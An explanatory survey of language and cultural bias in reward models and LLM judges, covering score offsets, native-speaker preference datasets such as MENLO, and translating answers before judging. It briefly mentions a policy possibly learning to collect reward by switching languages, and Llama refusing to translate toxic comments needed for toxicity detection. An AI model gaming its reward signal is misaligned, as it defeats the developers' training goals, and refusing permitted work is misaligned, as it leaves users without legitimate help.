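# Remedies for language and cultural bias in reward models and AI judges

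## How judges come to favour a language or a culture, and what a fix must show

Companies that build large language models cannot pay people to read everything the models write, so they leave much of the grading to other models. A reward model learns from human or machine preferences to score answers, and its scores serve as a training signal. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade an answer or compare two. Both kinds of learned judge work unevenly across languages. Researchers had tested reward models mostly in English when Gureja and colleagues built *M-RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark in 23 languages, and found a significant gap between English and the rest. A judge can also apply the habits of one culture to questions that come from another. Because judges' scores steer the training of other models, such errors can end up in what those models write.

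### From preference pairs to a trained model

The raw material of a reward model is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the better answer. A scalar reward model, which outputs one number per answer, usually learns from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and the worse answer, the loss is

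L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the better answer wins. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69, while a gap of 2 gives 88% and a loss of 0.13, so training raises the better answer's score relative to the other's. A generative reward model writes out reasoning or a verdict in text instead of giving only a number.

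The policy is the model trained on these scores. In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes several new answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes answers that scored above a baseline more likely and the others less likely. RLOO's baseline for each answer is the mean score of the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the mean score of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs without a reward model in the loop, but a learned judge often labels those pairs, so its errors can still reach the policy.

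The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model adds a constant b to the score of every Swahili answer, and every Swahili training pair compares two Swahili answers. Then b cancels, and the loss is the same whether b is 0 or 5, so training does not push b towards zero. The value of b presumably comes from what the underlying language model learned before preference training.

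### Three faults

That constant b is a language offset, the amount the judge adds to or subtracts from a score because of the answer's language. For example, a judge scoring two English answers and two Swahili answers might add 0.5 to each English score and nothing to the Swahili scores.

| Answer | True quality | Offset | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, better | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| English, weaker | 0.6 | +0.5 | 1.1 |
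| Swahili, better | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Swahili, weaker | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The judge ranks both same-language pairs correctly, scoring the better English answer 1.5 against 1.1 and the better Swahili answer 1.2 against 0.9. But it also scores the best English answer above the best Swahili answer, 1.5 to 1.2, although the Swahili answer is better. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these scores give the English answer a 57% chance of being the better one, where the true qualities imply 45%. A pass mark of 1.0 also admits the weaker English answer (quality 0.6) and rejects the weaker Swahili answer (quality 0.9). Subtracting 0.5 from every English score corrects all of these errors.

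Whether the offset harms a policy depends on how the training uses the scores. If the policy answers Swahili prompts only in Swahili, every answer in the group carries the same offset, and RLOO's baseline subtracts it. The offset does harm when the policy can vary the language of its answers, because this judge scores an English reply to a Swahili prompt 0.5 higher than an equally good Swahili reply.

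A ranking error occurs when the judge prefers the worse of two answers in the same language. Adjusting each language's scores by a constant cannot repair it, because both answers receive the same adjustment. One example is a preference for translationese, the unnatural phrasing that translated text carries over from its source. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* documents that LLM judges systematically favour machine-translated text over human-written references, most of all in low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training. This is an error only if the human text is better, which is usually true but not guaranteed. Judges also make cruder mistakes. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) deliberately damaged good answers, for instance by cutting sentences or altering numbers, and asked a small open model,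 Qwen2.5-7B, to pick the undamaged version. It did so in 81.5% of judgments in English and 66% in Swahili. The test used only ten source answers per language, so these figures are more an illustration of the problem than an estimate of its size.

The third fault is applying one culture's norms to another's question. Suppose a user in Japan asks, in Japanese, what to give at a colleague's wedding. One answer recommends cash in a ceremonial envelope, in an amount that does not divide evenly by two. The other recommends a gift from the couple's registry. A judge whose preferences come from American annotators may well choose the registry, even if its Japanese is flawless and it treats Japanese and English answers alike. Watts and colleagues (2024) found that LLM judges agree less with human raters on answers with culturally specific nuances. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge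 in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026), which surveys 33 papers on multilingual judging including theirs, treats linguistic and cultural competence as dimensions that can vary independently, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

### How large the language effect is, and which way it points

A January 2026 experiment measured language bias in pairwise judging, where the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. The researchers used OpenAI's translation of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, into 14 languages. They paired each question's correct option with one wrong option. After filtering, they had 11,478 parallel questions in each language and in English. The prompt told the judges to ignore the language of the answers and reply with only "1" or "2".

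When both answers were in the same language, the judges did better in European languages than in Asian or African ones, and the gap was wider in cultural and social subjects than in science and mathematics. When only one answer was in English, most models tended to favour it whether or not it was correct. The language of the answers mattered more than the language of the question. The researchers also tested whether the judges were just rewarding text that was more predictable to them. They fitted a regression that explained a judge's preference by the difference in perplexity between the two answers (a measure of how surprising a text is to a model), then added language as a predictor. For the multilingual judge M-Prometheus 14B, adding language improved the fit most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. Unfamiliar wording accounts for some of the bias, but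 evidently not all of it.

Judges that score one answer at a time lean the other way, giving higher scores to languages that are scarcer on the web. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four reward models and four LLM judges identical content in 23 languages. The LLM judges' average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a scale of 1 to 5. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic scored near the top with nearly every judge, while English, French, Italian and Spanish scored near the bottom. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of the web and its average score was −0.81. Two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

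None of this was visible in the usual accuracy figures. The researchers set one pass mark for all languages at the median score and counted how many answers cleared it. The share that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points, and by up to 34 points even among cases where the judge ranked more than 95% of pairs correctly. In one example, the question is "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", and the better answer challenges the premise while the worse one accepts it. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English, which failed the pass mark, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, which cleared it.

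In this data the English text is the original and everything else is a translation, so English may score lowest partly because judges like the style of translated text. That cannot fully explain the differences, since Hindi and Italian are both translations and still score at opposite ends of the range. Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges apply a looser standard to text in an unfamiliar language. Across languages, scores did rise with an answer's total surprisal, which measures how improbable the answer is under the judge's underlying model (a rank correlation of 0.81). But within a single language the link was erratic, and on chat questions answers with higher surprisal tended to score lower. Language still predicted scores after the researchers controlled for surprisal.

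So the two experiments differ on who benefits. Aya Expanse 32B and M-Prometheus 14B were judges in both, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the whole difference. More likely the format matters, because judging an English answer next to a Yoruba one is a different task from judging the Yoruba answer alone. An offset measured in one format therefore shouldn't be used to correct a judge working in another.

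Where the format stays fixed, subtracting each language's offset cut the gap in pass rates by 60.9% on average in the same data. The rest of the gap remained because scores spread more widely in some languages than in others, and because 18.8% of the variance in the centred scores lay in the interaction between language and item, meaning that particular answers gain or lose from a particular language. The correction also depends on identifying the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in an English frame, an off-the-shelf language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share of answers that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

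### Four tests for a remedy

Developers can cite several kinds of evidence that a remedy works. The easiest to collect is accuracy on labelled pairs, the share of preference pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the better label. The two answers in a pair are nearly always in the same language, so this test catches ranking errors within a language but, as the table above showed, misses an offset between languages.

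Cross-lingual consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. With two languages, researchers can count the verdicts that flip. With many, they often use Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance, so that 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level. High accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency. If a judge errs on 10% of pairs in each of two languages, anywhere from 0% to 20% of its verdicts can flip between right and wrong, depending on how many of the errors fall on the same pairs.

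*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) measured where real judges fall in that range. It used LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs with objective labels. A language model rewrote each pair in Chinese and in a Chinese–English mixture, with instructions to preserve every mistake, and four commercial judges compared the answers in each version. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed with the language. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was right on 87.5% of English comparisons and 83.3% of Chinese ones. With those accuracies, anywhere from 4.2% to 29.2% of its verdicts could have flipped between right and wrong, and 10.9% did. On the easiest part of the set, where average accuracy in English was 92.7%, 12.9% of verdicts still changed between English and Chinese.

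Reversing the order of the two answers in English changed 12.1% of verdicts on average, about as many as changing the language did. Yin also asked the judges to compare a good English answer with its own Chinese translation. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and chose Chinese more often in the rest, which suggests instability rather than a fixed preference for English. However, no bilingual reader checked the full set of machine translations, so some flips may reflect translations that altered an answer. Excluding 19 items flagged by an automatic check lowered the range of verdicts that changed with the language to between 9.1% and 13.8%.

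A judge can be consistent without being right. One that always picks the longer answer will be very consistent across languages and often wrong in all of them. The judge in the wedding example can choose the gift registry in every language and score perfectly on consistency while making a bad recommendation each time. Training a judge to repeat its English verdicts in other languages could have this result.

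Researchers therefore need to compare the judge with native speakers. Accuracy on labelled pairs is not a substitute, because many multilingual test sets are translated from English and keep the original labels. Whoever decided which answer was better may not have had, for example, a Japanese wedding guest in mind. Native speakers also disagree with one another, so a judge's agreement with them should be compared with how often two native speakers agree, and it matters which speakers the researchers asked. Of the 33 papers in the survey, 23 compared their judge with human ratings or gold labels in at least one language, two checked only its internal consistency, and eight ran no direct check. At least one of the 23 used a judge for five languages but validated it against human ratings only in English, where the check was least needed.

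The last test is the quality of a policy trained using the judge. Evaluators usually report it as a win rate, the share of comparisons that the policy wins against a baseline. Native speakers, or a judge that was not used in the training, should decide those comparisons. Agreement with native speakers on a fixed set of pairs does not guarantee a good policy either, because those pairs contain answers that existing models happened to write. Training pushes the policy towards whatever answers score highest, including rare ones on which the judge is badly wrong (over-optimization).

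A judge that fails an earlier test may still work for training a policy. A score offset between languages that makes a shared pass mark unreliable may do no harm in training if every answer the policy tries is in the same language. Zhou and colleagues raise the possibility that a policy could learn to collect reward by switching languages, but they did not train one to test this.

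## Preferences collected from native speakers: MENLO's 47 language varieties

Researchers can use labels from native speakers to test or train a judge. Translated preference pairs lack these labels because they keep the labels given to the English originals.

The English label still works well enough after translation when the worse answer is worse for a reason that survives translation, such as an arithmetic mistake. It doesn't cover qualities that the English text lacked. Korean verbs, for example, mark how formally a speaker addresses the listener, and English verbs do not. A translator has to pick a level of formality and will probably pick the same one for both answers, in which case the translated pair can't teach a reward model to prefer the right level. Translation can also make the better answer the worse one. Native or expert speakers on the *M-RewardBench* team judged 50 of its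 translated items again in Indonesian and Spanish, and some of the Indonesian choices differed from the English label.

### What the MENLO raters judged

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties for Meta, work they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The dataset treats Mexican and European Spanish as separate varieties, covers four kinds of English, and includes Hindi, Urdu and Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters, as many people type them. It is based on audience design, a theory the sociolinguist Allan Bell set out in 1984, which holds that people adjust their style to whoever they are addressing. There is therefore no single native style for a model to match, so most of the prompts imply a listener or a place.

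Raters judged each answer on one of four dimensions. The last column gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, like Fleiss' kappa, and also handles missing ratings.

| Dimension | What raters assessed | Example of a question | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Grammar, clarity and coherence, compared with an expert native speaker | What would you change in your country's education system? | 0.82 |
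| Tone | Whether the answer is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair | A user has felt stuck for weeks | 0.86 |
| Localized tone | Local expressions, politeness and cultural fit | How do I politely ask for a second helping at a friend's family gathering in this country? | 0.83 |
| Localized factuality | Correct and complete local facts | What would a host family here ask me to do before this holiday, and what does it symbolize? | 0.84 |

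The researchers wrote the prompts as English templates with blanks for a country, nationality or holiday. Native speakers from each region translated the templates and filled in the blanks. Two models answered each prompt directly in the target language. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5, some of them with web search. Raters graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher grade was counted as preferred, with ties allowed.

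The native speakers graded answers using a written rubric that defined each score. On localized factuality, an answer deserves a 1 if it treats basic local customs as exotic when explaining them to local people, and a 5 if even a local would find depth in it. An English label could hardly capture that difference, because an explanation that helps an American reader may patronize a Swedish one. The English templates are still a limitation, and Whitehouse and colleagues concede that prompts written independently in each language would better reflect how its speakers talk.

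### Who the raters were

A vendor supplied most of the raters. Where possible, it recruited them from places where the language is commonly used. It also verified their identity and location and required a fluency certificate. For 43 of the 47 varieties, the researchers also hired an expert after a 30-minute language interview. At least three people graded each pair. If an expert had graded an answer, the researchers used the expert's grade as the label. Otherwise, they averaged the grades.

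The number of people who gave these preferences is unclear. The recruitment description lists three vendor raters per language, a summary table lists 1,934 annotators, and the conference poster by Whitehouse and colleagues gives "450+". The 1,934 is a sum over the four dimensions, so it counts people twice if they worked on two of them. Even 450 people would average fewer than ten per variety, which is not many to represent the speakers of Hindi or Modern Standard Arabic.

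Those few raters agreed closely. Alpha was 0.84 overall and ranged by language from 0.79 (Czech, Russian and European Spanish) to 0.85 (Gujarati and Swahili). In a pilot, the researchers graded localized tone themselves in five languages they speak, and only 75% of their paired ratings fell within one grade of each other. After they revised the prompts and guidelines, the final raters reached 84%, although agreement in Italian fell from 79% to 71%.

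Some of this agreement probably comes from the instructions rather than from shared instinct. Before they started, raters took practice tests on English examples that the researchers had already graded, and an expert who scored below 80% had to retrain. This screens out careless raters, but it may also push careful raters towards the researchers' standard when their local standard is different.

### How well untrained judges did

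Whitehouse and colleagues held out 1,766 pairs to test eight models as LLM judges. In the pointwise setup a judge saw and graded one answer at a time, and in the pairwise setup it saw both answers and graded each. The researchers inferred which answer the judge preferred from its grades rather than asking the judge directly, and they counted equal grades as a tie. A judge that guessed at random among win, loss and tie would be right a third of the time. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge's grades implied the right outcome.

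| Judge | Pointwise, no rubric | Pointwise, rubric | Pairwise, no rubric | Pairwise, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.7% | 41.7% | 57.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.3% | 42.2% | 59.2% | 59.1% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 45.1% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 42.9% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5% | 40.5% | 54.1% | 57.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41.3% | 42.2% | 55.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.5% | 37.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
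| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 39.9% | 49.6% | 50.5% |

Showing the judge both answers together helped far more than anything else, adding between 10 and 18 points. The rubric added 2.5 points on average to pointwise judging and about 1 point to pairwise judging. Including three graded examples in the prompt did little for pointwise judges, which stayed about 15 points behind pairwise ones on average. The coarse scale may be part of the reason, because a judge that grades two answers separately and gives each a 4 scores them as tied, even if it would have seen a difference side by side.

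It is harder to say how far these judges fall short of people. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that untrained judges remain below human quality, but they don't report how often a single human rater reaches the same outcome as the label, so GPT-4.1's 59% can't be compared with a human figure. Alpha is the only statistic they give for both, and the pairwise judges with a rubric score between 0.80 and 0.86, about the same as the 0.84 among the raters. Similar alphas don't mean the judges are as good as people, because alpha can be high despite many errors. Qwen3-4B reached 0.84 while matching the human grade on only 43% of answers, presumably because a miss of one grade lowers alpha only slightly. Scoring each rater against the others, the way the judges were scored, would give the missing human figure.

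The judges were weak on localized factuality. Pairwise judges with a rubric got 38% to 43% of outcomes right there, compared with 60% to 70% on tone. The human raters agreed about local facts as closely as about the other dimensions, so noisy labels are unlikely to explain the gap. The judges probably lack the local knowledge, in which case a better rubric won't help much. The researchers suggest giving judges search tools instead.

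### Training a judge on the labels

The remaining pairs, about 4,700, were used to train two judges, Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers, and Llama 4 Scout, a much larger one that does not. In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to output the human grades directly. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the judge wrote out its reasoning and then its two grades.

For each answer, the judge earned a reward of 1 point for matching the human grade exactly and 0.5 for a grade one step away. It earned another point if its grades put the two answers in the right order or correctly tied them. It lost 1 point for a missing grade and 0.2 for bad formatting. Suppose people graded two answers 4 and 3. A judge that grades them 4 and 3 earns 3 points, and one that grades them 5 and 3 earns 2.5. One that grades them 4 and 4 earns 1.5 because it misses the preference, and one that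 grades them 3 and 4 earns 1.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Supervised | 53.7% | 60.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 58.8% | 61.1% |

Reinforcement learning added about 3 points to the small model and 6 to the large one. Supervised training made Qwen3-4B worse, probably because the training targets contained grades but no reasoning. With 1,766 test pairs, the standard error on each figure is a little over 1 point. The trained Qwen3-4B's lead over GPT-4.1 (60.0% against 59.2%) could easily be chance, but Llama 4 Scout's lead of more than 3 points probably isn't. None of the commercial models in the comparison is still current.

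Whitehouse and colleagues also tested the parts of the reward separately. Qwen3-4B scored 58.3% on preferences when trained on exact matches alone. Adding half credit for near misses cut this to 51.5%, while adding a bonus for the right order instead raised it to 60.5%. I suspect the drop comes from hedging, where the judge gives both answers a safe middle grade to collect partial credit and so calls too many ties. Adding both parts gave 60.0% on preferences but the best grades, with a macro-F1 (precision and recall combined, averaged over the five grades) of 39.4, against 37.1 for exact matches alone.

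Multi-task learning here means training one judge on all four dimensions rather than a separate judge for each. The joint judge's accuracy differed from that of the separate judges by less than 2 points on fluency, tone and localized tone. On localized factuality, it got 38.9% of outcomes right, compared with 42.1% for a judge trained on that dimension alone and 42.9% for the untrained model. So the case for multi-task learning is that a developer needs only one judge.

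Results for single languages are much less reliable. Each variety has only about 38 test pairs, so the standard error is near 8 points. The trained Qwen3-4B's accuracy ranged from 82% in Turkish to 38% in Bengali, a gap too wide to be noise alone, but its 15-point loss in European Spanish is a difference of only six pairs. The strangest result is in romanized Egyptian Arabic, where training raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 28% to 94%. The model improved by only 4 to 5 points overall, which suggests that it learned a pattern in that variety's labels rather than Egyptian Arabic.

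The researchers then used the trained Qwen3-4B judge as a generative reward model to train another model. Human raters preferred the resulting model, though by a smaller margin than LLM judges did.

### Other collections of human preferences

Other programmes have collected preferences from people in several countries or languages, with different aims. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released NVIDIA's general-purpose preference data, a fifth of it in languages other than English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released Meta's Community Alignment data, which is about differences in values. PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) also concerns values and recorded people's live conversations with language models.

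| Data | Collected by | Who judged | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENLO | Whitehouse and colleagues | Raters from each region, mostly through a vendor | 47 varieties | 6,423 pairs |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | Wang and colleagues | Fluent speakers, through the company Translated | 13 | 8,063 pairs |
| Community Alignment | Zhang and colleagues | Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | 233,319 comparisons |
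| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | About 1,500 people from 75 countries | Mostly English | About 8,000 conversations |

HelpSteer3 uses prompts that people typed into ChatGPT before April 2023, so its mix of languages follows usage. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part, and Indonesian makes up 2%, or about 170 pairs. For each prompt, three to five people compared two answers and rated one from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other. They were told to penalize answers in the wrong language. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.857 (weighted kappa), but they calculated it after keeping only the three ratings that agreed most on each pair and dropping pairs where even those three differed widely.

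The choice of vendor may also have shaped the labels. Raters from Translated chose mild verdicts such as "slightly better" more often than those from Scale AI, who judged the English parts. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the vendors' training or the easier multilingual prompts caused this. Either way, a reward model trained on preference strength, as theirs is, would learn weaker preferences in Chinese than in English.

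Wang and colleagues' reward model trained on the multilingual pairs alone scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can spot a subtly wrong answer, against 79.9% for the one trained on the English parts. RM-Bench is in English, so the result is weak evidence about other languages. The multilingual model did better because it was less biased toward long answers. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, its accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the English-trained model's fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. Yet the policy trained against the English reward model improved far more on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0, against 69.8 with the multilingual reward model. Arena Hard is also in English, and Wang and colleagues report no test of either policy in the 13 languages.

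### When speakers of one language disagree

MENLO and HelpSteer3 both reduce several ratings to one label, which makes sense for grammar but less for values. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts and chose among four answers. Three of the answers were model-generated, and the researchers had curated them to differ in values. For 70% of the prompts, these three differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In all five countries, substantial numbers of people fell into every combination of the two. A majority vote among three French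 raters therefore depends on which three people the vendor recruited as well as on what French people prefer.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models. When answering in English, nearly all of them gave secular, self-expressive answers, which matched 41% of the human scores. Better raters cannot fix this problem, because people can only choose among the answers they are shown. If both answers to the Japanese wedding question recommend the couple's registry, a Japanese rater cannot express a preference for the envelope of cash.

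When the researchers drew four answers independently from one model, only 15% of the sets on average contained an answer with traditional values. When they asked the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", 60% did. They then used PRISM to try to steer models towards each end of the two dimensions with prompting, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. All four methods struggled with PRISM's original answers, although 21 different models had written them, and did much better when one model had written the answers as a deliberately varied set. Community Alignment uses such sets, and more than 2,500 of them have at least ten raters each, so a developer can see how opinion splits and not only which answer won.

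### Native labels against translated ones

None of the work above fairly tests whether native labels beat translated ones, though the idea is plausible and developers often assume it. A fair test would train the same model separately on equal numbers of each and compare the results on new judgments by native speakers.

*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) makes the closest comparison at equal size. It machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into four other languages, then trained separate reward models on the English version and on each translation, starting from two small multilingual models. In general, the English-trained models scored higher in the target languages than the models trained on translations into those languages. The advantage was at least 4.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B and at most 4.3 for Qwen2.5-3B. So machine translation damages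 preference data enough that a model can do better by learning in English and transferring. But native speakers labelled none of the data, and the test set was a translated English benchmark, which would not test whether a model knows, for example, how to address an older person in Korean.

In MENLO, Qwen3-4B scored 56.5% across all languages when trained only on the English pairs, 60.0% when trained on every variety, and 57.1% with no training. But English accounts for four of the 47 varieties, and every variety has about the same number of pairs, so the English-only judge was trained on less than a tenth of the data. It could have scored lower than the judge trained on every variety because it had fewer languages or because it had fewer pairs.

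A larger obstacle is that a native dataset like MENLO differs from a translated one in several ways at once. Its prompts have local content, models wrote its answers in the target language, and native speakers labelled them. A cheaper experiment could isolate the effect of the labels by training reward models on two copies of the same translated pairs, one with the English labels and one relabelled by native speakers. The *M-RewardBench* case study had native speakers rejudge 50 items but trained no model on them. The possible gain from relabelling depends on how many labels native speakers change. If they change only a few in a hundred, the two copies will produce nearly the same reward model, and a developer would do better to spend the raters' time on local prompts and answers that translated data lacks.

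## Translating answers into English before judging them

Native speakers' labels are slow and expensive to collect, and most learned judges work best in English. A developer can therefore machine-translate the user's prompt and each answer into English, have a judge grade the translations, and attach the grades to the original answers. In *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025), for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded English translations of answers that models had written in five other languages. The same method can also produce training labels. Okapi, a 2023 project that trained chat models in many languages, had ChatGPT rank answers after translating them into English.

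Two other methods use English but leave the answers in their original language.

| Method | Prompt and answers | Instructions and rubric | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then judge | English translation | English | None |
| English instructions | Original language | English | None |
| English reference | Original language | English | English |

### How much a judge could gain

Yin tested four judges on English, Chinese and mixed-language versions of the same answer pairs, and all four were most accurate in English. The results give a rough idea of how much translation could help. The table counts a tie as half right, and its last column is calculated from Yin's figures.

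| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Break-even loss, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 7% |

Translation pays off only if the judge's better reading of English outweighs whatever the translation loses. Suppose translation wipes out the difference between the two answers in a share t of pairs, so that the judge has to guess. If the judge is right on a share E of English pairs and a share C of Chinese ones, translating helps when

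(1 − t)E + 0.5t > C, which means t < (E − C) / (E − 0.5).

Translating answers into English would help GPT-4.1 Mini judge them even if translation ruined a fifth of the pairs, but it would help DeepSeek V4 Flash only if it ruined fewer than 7%. The case for translating therefore gets weaker as judges improve. The true margins are probably smaller, because mistakes in the machine-translated Chinese versions would have lowered the judges' scores in Chinese.

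Translation would help by making verdicts more consistent, since Yin found no systematic preference for English to remove. The judges were less consistent outside English. Reversing the order of the answers changed 14.9% of verdicts in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text, against 12.1% in English. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure rose from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in mixed text. The prompt had already told the judges not to favour a language, so that instruction alone doesn't fix the inconsistency.

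### Toxic comments in 17 languages

In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a team from Meta, University College London and the University of the Basque Country tested translation on a narrower task, deciding whether an online comment is toxic. They compared three pipelines built on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In direct judging, Llama labelled the original comment. In translate-then-judge, Llama translated the comment into English and then labelled the translation. In translate-then-classify, Llama translated the comment and toxic-bert, a small classifier trained on English comments, labelled the translation.

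Across all languages, translate-then-judge was slightly more accurate than direct judging, and translate-then-classify was slightly more accurate than either. The differences were much larger in the seven lower-resource languages. Translate-then-judge beat direct judging in six of them, and translate-then-classify was the most accurate of the three methods in six. Because Llama was both translator and judge, it may have understood more of these languages than it could use when it had to read and judge in one step.

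The team also compared translation with classifiers that read the original language but were trained on different data. For each language, they used the best combination of translator and classifier. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows most of the languages, ordered by number of documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text.

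| Language | Web documents (millions) | Direct classifier | Translate-then-classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| German | 428 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Levantine Arabic | 58 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 48 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | 36 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 21 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 14 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
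| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Translation did better in 13 of the 16 languages, but in four of those (Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada) both methods did worse than chance. The seventeenth language, Amharic, has the least web text, and translation reached 0.99 on it, against 0.88 for a classifier trained on Amharic data. Amharic and the bottom six rows of the table are the seven languages with the least web text. If these are the seven that the team counted as low-resource, "six of seven" makes the result sound much better than it is. A classifier can also reach high accuracy while detecting almost nothing if most comments are harmless and it labels nearly all of them harmless.

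The results for Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada may not be due to the languages themselves. The comments in all five come from one dataset, whose annotators may have had a different idea of abuse from the people who labelled the classifiers' training data. Elsewhere, with the classifiers held fixed, translating helped more for languages with more web text and better translations. The team warns that translation could therefore widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages.

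Llama also sometimes refused to translate toxic comments, which are the ones a judge of harmful content has to catch. Fine-tuning it on translation data reduced refusals in every language and raised the AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones.

These results carry over only partly to judging answers. A toxicity detector checks for one property, and a threat is usually still recognizable after translation, but a judge of answer quality may have to choose between two decent answers that differ in correctness, completeness and tone. The team did not test the closest equivalent of translate-then-classify, which would be scoring translated answers with an English reward model.

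### Translated against original text

There is some evidence on judging quality in low-resource languages, and it favours leaving the text untranslated. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared LLM judges' scores with human ratings of about 12,600 machine translations for African languages. In the translate-then-judge condition, one prompt asked the judge to translate the text into English and then score it. The table gives the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings.

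| Judge | English instructions, original text | Instructions in the text's language, original text | Translate, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.326 | 0.219 | 0.244 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.406 | 0.455 | 0.331 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.335 | 0.356 | 0.250 |

Translating the answers into English lowered all four judges' agreement with people by 0.075 to 0.132, compared with using English instructions alone. With this many ratings, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The best language for the instructions depended on the judge: instructions in the text's own language gave Gemma its highest agreement with people and Aya its lowest. Native speakers had checked only some of these translated instructions, so poor translation may explain part of Aya's drop.

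This is close to the worst case for translating answers before judging them, though. The raters were grading translations, and translating them again, into English, hides the fluency and terminology that the judges' rubric covered. The judge also did the translating itself, and a dedicated translation system might have done better.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) checked more directly whether judging in English changes the scores. They asked 11 models, in eight languages, about 144 situations in which a government limits a human right, for instance by detaining people without charge. They translated the non-English answers into English, and GPT-4.1 then rated every answer from 1 (strongly rejects the action) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

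For the check, another judge, Gemma 3 27B, scored the answers both in their original language and in English translation. The two sets of scores had similar distributions for most combinations of language and model, with a low Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero means identical). In Zulu, however, the judge scored the translated answers as more favourable to limiting rights and gave more of them extreme scores. The researchers suspect that translation lost information. That would fit their scale, where 4 means "conditionally endorse", because an answer that lost its conditions in translation would become a 5. Zulu also fared worst when the researchers translated the scenarios out of English and back, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.81, against 0.92 to 0.96 for the other languages.

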